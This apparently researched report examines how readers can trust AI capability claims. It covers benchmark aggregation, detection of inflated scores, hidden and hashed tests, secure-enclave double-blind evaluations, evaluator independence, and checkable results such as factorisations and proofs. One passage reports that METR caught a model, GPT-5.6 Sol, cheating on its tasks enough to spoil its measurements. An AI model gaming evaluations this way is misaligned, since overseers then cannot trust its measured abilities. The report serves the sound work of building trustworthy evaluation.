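Readers of an announcement can't retrain the models in it, but they can look at many scores together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reasons that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about any single mathematics test. If many tests have different faults, the faults should partly cancel, so the combined estimate can be better than any single score.

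The obvious ways of combining tests can give misleading rankings. For example, if model X beats model Y on two tests and loses to it on a third, X leads with an average rank of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. If two weak models then join the ranking, and they come last on the first two tests but beat X, though not Y, on the third, X's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. Y stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt warns that adding weak models can change the order at the top of popular multi-task benchmarks, and that the risk grows as the tasks become more varied.

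Designers of school examinations have a better method, called item response theory, for comparing pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to whole benchmarks. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% for far more able models and 0% for far less able ones, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast it changes in between. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

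Models can be compared even if they haven't all been scored on every benchmark. If models P and Q have both been scored on one benchmark, and Q and R on another, then P and R can be compared through Q. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Epoch AI used this method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives an index value of 142 for one version of GPT-5 mini, which scored 78% on a mock high-school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Both scores are consistent with a single level of ability once the calculation accounts for FrontierMath being harder.

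How much information a score carries also depends on the benchmark's slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level sharply but provides little information about the rest.

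The method can also expose an inflated score. For example, suppose a model with a true ability of 145 takes four tests with difficulties of 130, 140, 150 and 160, all with a slope of 0.1. Its developer has trained it heavily for test C, the one with a difficulty of 150, so it scores 70% there instead of the 38% its ability would produce. A least-squares fit to all four published scores gives an ability of about 150.3.

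| Test | Difficulty | Honest score | Published score | Prediction from the fit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 82% | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| B | 140 | 62% | 62% | 74% | −12 |
| C | 150 | 38% | 70% | 51% | +19 |
| D | 160 | 18% | 18% | 27% | −9 |

Test C stands out because the model does much better on it than its other results predict. Leaving it out brings the estimate back to 145. Even if nobody noticed the problem, more tests would reduce its effect. With twenty tests spread over the same four difficulties, one equally inflated score would raise the estimate by only about one point.

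A gap of this kind can come from a real specialty as well as from gaming. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had concentrated on different abilities. An outlier is a reason to test the model on new questions of the same type, which could show whether its score rests on memorized answers.

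The index predicts the rest fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in results. It also shows long-term trends, because it can compare models from different years even if they weren't given the same tests. By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The rate of improvement seemed to nearly double in April 2024, but this finding is less certain, because the method for detecting accelerations gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations that contained none.

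Epoch AI also addresses selective reporting by running some tests itself, collecting other results from independent leaderboards, and including them all whether or not they favor the developer. Luck can still affect the scores, because when Ho and colleagues had several results for a model under different test settings, they used the highest.

### Does the common factor measure ability?

If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the tests must have something in common. Kearns used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard to study what that was. Social scientists had analyzed such scores with methods psychologists use for human intelligence, which explain many test results by a few hidden abilities. Computer scientists had started from scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size. Kearns argues that both approaches mostly ended up measuring model size. Larger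 models did better at nearly everything, so the strongest common factor closely tracked the number of parameters.

Kearns's alternative treats size as one cause of a model's abilities, and those abilities, together with measurement error, as the cause of its scores. It fitted the data better than the psychologists' model and predicted results on unseen tests better than the scaling-law model. This supports the basic idea behind an index, because the scores did contain information about abilities that carried over to new tests. It also weakens the case for summing up a model in a single number. Epoch AI's index uses benchmark scores but no information about size, so it may partly measure how large a model is. This does little harm in a broad comparison, because size does improve performance, but it matters more to someone choosing between two models of similar size with different strengths.

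### A bias that every test shares

An inflated score shows up in an index only if it is out of line with the other scores, so inflation that affects them all goes undetected. Suppose the developer in the example trains its model on exam-style questions in general, and this raises every score as much as five more points of ability would. The four scores become 88%, 73%, 50% and 27%, exactly what would be expected from a model with an ability of 150. Adding twenty more tests with the same weakness would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimize for benchmarks. It adds that developers of models with downloadable weights may do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading commercial ones than they are.

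Gregory Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure because people design and select tests with current models in view. METR's time-horizon trend, which tracks the length of task that models can complete, also seemed to speed up in 2024, which Ho and colleagues noted was consistent with their own result. Lewis replies that a flaw common to both measures could have produced both accelerations. He also doubts that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability, because the spacing depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

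Defenders reply that a shared bias does less harm to comparisons than to individual scores. If every model's index value is five points too high, the order is still correct. A constant bias doesn't change the trend either. If the bias grows from five points to eight in a year when the index rises by fifteen, twelve of those fifteen points are real. Lewis himself accepts part of this argument, agreeing in the discussion of his post that models that do better on one measure tend to do better on most, and that this gives some meaning to calling one model more capable than another.

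The reply works well for large differences, since no plausible amount of exam practice explains the whole distance between GPT-4 and the models of late 2026. It works less well for small ones, because the bias differs between models. The experiments with equal practice found that newer models had gained 7 points from it on one test and 19 on another. If one developer prepares its models more thoroughly than its rivals for every public test, the resulting lead will look the same in the index as a lead in ability. Telling the two apart requires a test the developer could not prepare for.

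## The case for hidden tests run by outsiders

Advocates of hidden tests want outsiders, rather than the developer, to control the questions and run the test, as an examination board does for schools. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that companies should not "check their own homework" on safety and security, whether AI proves to be an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. He founded the nonprofit AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) to promote outside audits. His reasoning applies just as well to capability scores.

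A developer that has never had access to a question can't have trained its model on it, deliberately or by accident. Accidents may be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of 31 models, about half of which showed strong evidence of leaked benchmark data. If its questions really are hidden, a test rules out memorized answers, though developers can still practice on similar questions. Evaluators have several ways of hiding questions, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest protection.

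### Unpublished questions and new questions

The simplest way to hide a test is to keep the questions off the internet and send them to the model through the developer's ordinary online service. This stops developers from picking up the questions by accident when they collect web pages for training, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends private questions for this reason. But a commercial model runs on its developer's computers, which receive every question in readable form. After a single test, the developer could have a copy of all the questions, though not the official answers.

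Evaluators usually rely on contracts and zero-logging, a promise not to store the questions. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that such measures have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. Trask and colleagues, many of whom also work at Google, point out that questions could still end up in later training data by mistake. An evaluator would be unlikely to notice.

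A single launch table can mix outside results like these with the company's own. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), the score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 comes from ARC Prize, the organization that maintains the test. The question set is labeled "semi-private", a fair description because the questions are unpublished but have passed through developers' servers. Google computed its models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam itself. Readers have to consult the notes on method to tell the two kinds of result apart.

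Evaluators can also use questions written after the developer trained the model. The comparison of old and new Codeforces problems, which exposed GPT-4's memorized answers, used this method. Readers then have to trust the developer only about when its training data ended.

This protection wears off as newer models arrive. LiveCodeBench, the coding test mentioned earlier, dates its problems so that testers can choose recent ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation*, published in March 2026, used 175 problems from January to May 2025. They were then ten to fourteen months old, so whether they were new to a given model depended on when its training data ended. Replacing the problems regularly costs money and makes it difficult to compare scores over time, because a new set may be harder than the last, as the remade ImageNet test seems to have been.

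### Publishing the answers in scrambled form

A test can be public while its answers stay secret. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing each answer as a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but there is no practical way to recover the text from the hash. Websites use this method to check passwords without storing them.

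Suppose a question asks for the standard name of a chemical, and the official answer is "acetylsalicylic acid". The test's author runs the question and answer together through the hash program, which returns a long string beginning, say, with 7f3a, and then publishes the question and the string. To grade a model, anyone can run the question and the model's answer through the same program. If the two strings match exactly, the answer is correct. The answer "aspirin" names the same substance but produces a different string, so it fails. The method therefore suits only questions whose answer has one exact, agreed wording.

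Bricman designed the method for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where a published answer key could serve as a manual. Experts send an auditor questions with hashed answers. The auditor forwards the questions, without the hashes, to the other experts, who answer them and hash their own answers. The auditor then keeps only the questions on which the hashes match, which removes disputed questions without revealing any answers to the auditor.

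This method is vulnerable to guessing, because anyone can hash a guess and compare it with the published string. If the answer is "yes" or "no", two guesses are enough. Bricman proposes using a deliberately slow hash program to counter this. With one setting he describes, each guess takes about a minute on a single core of a consumer processor. The table shows how long trying every possible answer would take at that speed.

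| Kind of answer | Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 17 hours | 1 minute |
| Name from a list of 100,000 chemicals | 100,000 | 69 days | 100 minutes |
| Ten random letters | 141 trillion | 268 million years | 268,000 years |

The school arithmetic answer from the start of this report, 150, would therefore stay secret for less than a day. A language model can speed up the guessing by generating likely answers to try first. If the right one is among the first 100, a single core finds it within 100 minutes.

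Hashing the question together with the answer gives some further protection, because an attacker then has to hash a list of chemical names again for each question, instead of hashing it once and looking up every answer in the benchmark.

Published hashes keep readable answers out of training data and let outsiders do the grading. They also prevent the author from quietly changing the answer key after the results come in, because a new answer would not match the old hash. But the questions are public, so a developer can pay experts to answer them and train its model on their answers. In that respect, hashing the answers protects a test less than keeping the questions secret does.

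### Giving outsiders more than customers get

Hidden questions are of limited use if the model refuses to answer them, or if the evaluator can't see how it reached its answers. Some developers therefore give outside evaluators more access than the public gets. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold. It also answered questions about risks inside the company.

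This kind of access helps an evaluator tell whether a model that fails a task is unable or unwilling to do it. It also makes cheating easier to catch, and METR caught enough to conclude that none of its scores was a robust measurement. But this access doesn't keep the questions secret. METR used the model through OpenAI's servers, so it had to send its tasks there.

An evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior. This is easy when anyone can download the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading commercial model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Companies guard the weights because they are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused.

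A government laboratory may be able to persuade some developers to hand over their models. The AI Technology Evaluation program, which NIST (2026) set up as a "neutral 3rd party", collects datasets from one group of participants and models from another. It opened in July with three tests and results from one model. NIST says in its *AITE FAQ* that it will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. It also warns against expecting results on its few tasks to carry over to new ones.

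### How a secure enclave works

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The two sides therefore need a computer that can hold both secrets without revealing either. They can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. A technician at the data center who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

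Encryption alone isn't enough, because the program inside the enclave has to read the questions and could send them somewhere else. The parties need to know which program is running, and they find out through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. As each layer of software loads, from the basic startup code to the evaluation program, the system computes its hash. This serves as a fingerprint, since changing a single line of code changes the hash.
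2. The chip signs a report that contains all the fingerprints.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has agreed to trust. It also sends a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. If everything matches, the party sends its secret material through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

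A fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the software is public and always builds into exactly the same file, so any outsider can build a copy and compute the fingerprint.

A developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide the code that grades it. PySyft, a program by the nonprofit OpenMined, lets each side upload its code with parts blacked out. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out, such as arithmetic on tables of numbers. Before anything runs, both sides must approve it and agree on who will receive the results. The party that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

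Users of an enclave still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not conspire against them, and that the software has no serious faults. But the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them severe, in the enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes settings files that the system loaded only after taking the fingerprint. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used these files to add malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

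### The pilot of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both sides had real secrets to protect, unlike in a 2024 rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That rehearsal, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

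The pilot had two tests. AVERI ran the first with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve for AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts were designed to draw out harmful answers about topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google supplied the model and a cloud computer with one Nvidia H100 chip, and OpenMined supplied PySyft.

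According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. In the first test, AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and graded them. MLCommons had kept the prompts from most members of its working groups.

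The procedure worked in the pilot, but Trask and colleagues report no scores, so readers cannot tell how safely the model behaved. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing load, by their estimate. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. They hope that standard software will eventually make the checks as automatic as those behind the padlock symbol in a web browser.

They also acknowledge gaps. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI could not inspect all of it, and the approved-list check did not cover it. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

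These gaps matter because users of an enclave have to trust the cloud company, and in this test that company, Google, had also developed the model being tested. Andrew Trask, the technical report's lead author, lists affiliations with both Google and OpenMined. Nobody has suggested that Google looked at the prompts, which would have been far harder than reading them in an ordinary server log. Still, a test in another company's cloud, with an independent party verifying the report, would give more reassurance to someone who doubts Google's word.

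The model was also small enough to run on a single chip, and old by the time of the announcement. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to June 17, 2025. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips, so a double-blind test of one would require a protected cluster. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

### Hidden questions can still be bad questions

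A perfectly secret test may still measure the wrong thing. If the collapsed-lung X-rays had been kept inside an enclave, the attestation report would have been valid, but the model would still have recognized chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

Secrecy can make faults in a test last longer. FutureHouse found the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions, which outsiders cannot do with a hidden test. The test's owner can reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing each set of questions after retiring it.

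Secrecy also does not prevent selective reporting. A developer can still submit ten versions of a model to a hidden test and announce only the best score. To prevent this, the evaluator has to limit the number of submissions or publish every result.

Evaluators can make similar mistakes. An evaluator who tries many instructions and settings on the test questions, and reports the best combination, has fitted the method to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential errors in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it advises using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody may look at during tuning, for the final score. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. With 500 tasks, only 100 to 150 would be left for that score, and at 80% correct the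 standard error would rise from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.0.

The network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. It advises them to keep complete logs and to record the exact version of the model, the company that served it and all settings. It also advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a faulty setup can make a model perform worse than it should. This comparison is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when a score is lower than the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

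### Who pays, who grants access and who can block a report

Outside evaluators need money and access to models, and AI companies can provide both. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and free use of their models. OpenMined depends on Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for its work on secure evaluation, and its early supporters included Google, Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field, and proposes a common fund paid for by the leading AI companies. Such a fund would weaken the link between a company's payments and its own results, although evaluators as a group would still depend on the industry's money.

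A company can influence evaluators more through access than through money, because it can withdraw the access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, which had no company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, supports outside assessments "in appropriate contexts", which seems to let its members decide which contexts are appropriate.

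Governments can negotiate access too. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). But a government can be as secretive as a company. The White House kept its framework for evaluating new models private, so outsiders can't judge what it means to pass. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that officials might quietly be deciding which companies get a head start. In September an alliance of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

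Another limit is the developer's power over publication, which METR has been unusually open about. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. It also says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR was free to publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore told readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

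METR had accepted the same condition for its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, and said then that the condition applied to none of its other published reports. Readers can't infer much from the absence of a warning in a report under this condition, because the company could have blocked one, though the findings METR did publish are no less accurate for it. An evaluator would give stronger evidence if its contract guaranteed the right to publish its conclusions, except for narrowly defined trade secrets.

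Formal audits may become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Their job is to monitor safety, so they may never examine the scores in a launch announcement.

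### Repeating an outsider's test

Independent replication, in which people who don't depend on the first tester repeat the measurement, is easiest when the benchmark is public and the model is on general sale. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and got 76.2%, the same figure Google had announced, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). The match is good evidence that Google reported its score honestly, but no evidence against contamination or faulty grading, because both testers used the same public tasks.

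Epoch AI measured a much lower score for o3 on FrontierMath than OpenAI did, which shows how useful a second measurement can be. Few others could repeat the test, because most of the problems are private. Keeping problems private protects a benchmark from developers, but it also prevents other evaluators from checking it unless the owner shares the questions or runs the test for them.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is even harder to repeat. Another group would need METR's private tasks, as well as the special version of the model and the raw reasoning that OpenAI provided. METR also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, because cheating had spoiled its own measurement.

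Government institutes have tried to make their tests comparable by running them together. In one joint exercise, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the cybersecurity part, and Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants focused on methods instead of scores because earlier exercises had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Two institutes can therefore get different results from the same model and tasks if their methods differ even slightly.

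In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. It makes an exception for sensitive material, such as questions about weapons. If evaluators publish their methods, others could apply them to hidden questions of their own. If several such tests ranked the models in the same order, readers would no longer have to rely on any one evaluator's word.

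## The case for results that anyone can check

Even a hidden test requires readers to trust someone, usually the evaluator. They need much less trust when a model finds something that people had searched for without success and anyone can quickly check that it is correct. Computer scientists call the evidence that makes such a quick check possible a certificate. Readers can check each result separately, so an honest developer no longer loses credit because others inflate their scores.

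In *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel lists what set one such result apart from ordinary claims about AI. It was verifiably true and far from trivial, people had tried and failed to solve the problem, and a general-purpose model had reportedly found the answer by itself. Outsiders can check all of this except the model's part in the work, for which they need the developer's account. Most of the argument about this kind of evidence is about that account.

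### Hard to find, easy to check

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. The simplest way to find them is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who already has the two factors, 83 and 97, can confirm the answer with a single multiplication, so the factors serve as its certificate.

As numbers grow, finding their factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this gap. Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* explains that computers multiply large primes easily, but recovering the primes from the product is very hard. To back up this claim, RSA's promoters published challenge numbers and offered prizes for factoring them. One of these numbers, RSA-896, has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. MathWorld (2005) listed it as open, with a prize of $75,000.

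Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the number RSA-896 with Claude on September 19, 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors, each 135 digits long. Finding them by dividing by one prime after another would have taken about 2 × 10¹³² divisions, which no computer could ever finish, and even specialists' much faster methods need enormous computing power. But anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, which an ordinary laptop does in an instant.

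A reader can check part of the factorization of RSA-896 by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. The factors begin with 6366 and 6472. Since 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20, their product should begin with 4120, and RSA-896 does.

LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* dates the previous public record to February 2020, when six researchers factored the 250-digit RSA-250. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026, first with RSA-260 and 16 days later with RSA-896. Readers can accept the new record without trusting Weis, Anthropic or a grader. Anthropic also could not have written an easy question to suit its model, because the challenge had been public for more than 20 years.

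### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A historical puzzle can have a certificate too. In 2000 NIST adopted a digital signature standard whose elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind the signatures, start from long arbitrary numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to hide a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known theory, that the NSA's Jerry Solinas made them by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

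In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that a team from Anthropic claimed it on October 15, 2026. Contrary to the joke theory, whoever made the seeds had taken the time on a computer's clock, in seconds since the start of 1970, and fed it to drand48, a standard random number generator. They then cut the generator's output into 20-byte pieces and tried each as a seed until one gave a suitable curve.

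For the widely used curve P-256, the clock stood at 871,696,354, or 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The published seed is the 1,842nd piece of output. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to verify the claim, and anyone else can do the same.

Coincidence can be ruled out. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or less than 2²⁶, so a searcher who tried 2¹³ pieces of output for each second would test fewer than 2³⁹ candidates. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte seeds. The chance that a wrong recipe would produce one particular published seed is therefore below 1 in 2¹²¹, or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, and this recipe produced the seeds of several curves. However, it also yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the others were missing.

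### The unit distance problem

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, though its training data may contain useful methods, as a mathematician's education does. Unsolved problems therefore avoid contamination without the secrecy that hidden tests require. A proof takes longer to check than a multiplication, but experts can usually check the proof in far less time than it took to find.

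In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 by 100 points, with neighbors one unit apart, has 19,800 such pairs. Reducing the spacing to a fifth of a unit raises the number to 56,248, because each point is now one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and also from those three steps away in one direction and four in the other (3² + 4² = 5²). A spacing of 1/√325 gives 94,280 pairs, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways: 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15².

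For larger grids, Erdős chose spacings based on numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways. The number of pairs then grows slightly faster than n, roughly like

n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. As n increases, the extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for 80 years most mathematicians believed him.

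On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding better arrangements. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the disproof the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The model used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the integers, in a way nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

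OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof's correctness and importance and gave a simpler version. Tim Gowers, who holds the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction "intimidating".

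OpenAI had invited these comments, so a skeptic might discount the praise. Other mathematicians' later work is better evidence of the proof's value, because they could hardly have built on an argument they did not understand. The proof was public, and within weeks they had improved the result substantially. Four of them, including Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of real numbers.

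### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how closely a standard formula estimates the number of primes below a number x. The hypothesis implies that the error is less than √x · ln(x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upward. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million. The formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many but within the limit of about 550.

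On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a wider family of functions. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo found no errors, and he links to the scripts so that others can repeat them.

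On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was attempting to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is also a better signal of ability than a problem that a company picks after solving it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. He argues that people could reasonably wonder whether earlier successes came from famous problems that happened to suit AI, but that for three decades the Riemann hypothesis had been the usual example of a result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still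 expected a proof in about 2035.

The Riemann and unit distance proofs came from two companies and are in different branches of mathematics. No faulty answer key or leaked test can account for them. A skeptic would now have to explain away a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, just as a developer would have to explain away a low score on a mathematics benchmark.

### When the answer was already in a paper

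All this assumes that nobody had solved the problem before. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, spread across about as many papers, and Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. A problem marked "open" on such a list is only one that the person maintaining it doesn't know a solution to.

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. People at OpenAI at first presented the finds on social media as solutions to unsolved problems, although ChatGPT had only found papers containing human-written proofs.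 They had to retract the claim when Bloom objected.

The same mistake is easy to make in good faith. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted what he believed to be the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had answered it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its search through 700 problems marked as open had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

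Even a problem designed to be new can fail this test. For a challenge called First Proof, mathematicians chose questions they had solved without yet publishing the solutions, and tested them on AI models to check that no answers were in the training data. But Martin Hairer, another winner of the Fields Medal, had overlooked a partial proof of his problem in an archived copy of his website.

A forgotten solution may well be in a model's training data, or a search tool may find it. Solving an unsolved problem is therefore stronger evidence of capability when more people would have noticed an earlier answer. For an obscure Erdős problem, perhaps nobody would. A few days after their disappointment over problem 333, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. No one found an earlier proof, but that is weaker evidence that none exists when few people have studied the problem.

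The objection that a model may have learned an existing solution has little force for the famous results. The Riemann hypothesis carried a $1 million prize, and many of the best mathematicians of the past century had worked on it, so an earlier proof would have been noticed. Specialists would have remembered an earlier solution to the unit distance problem because it would have contradicted what they believed. Someone might have factored RSA-896 in secret, but a model couldn't have learned factors that were never published.

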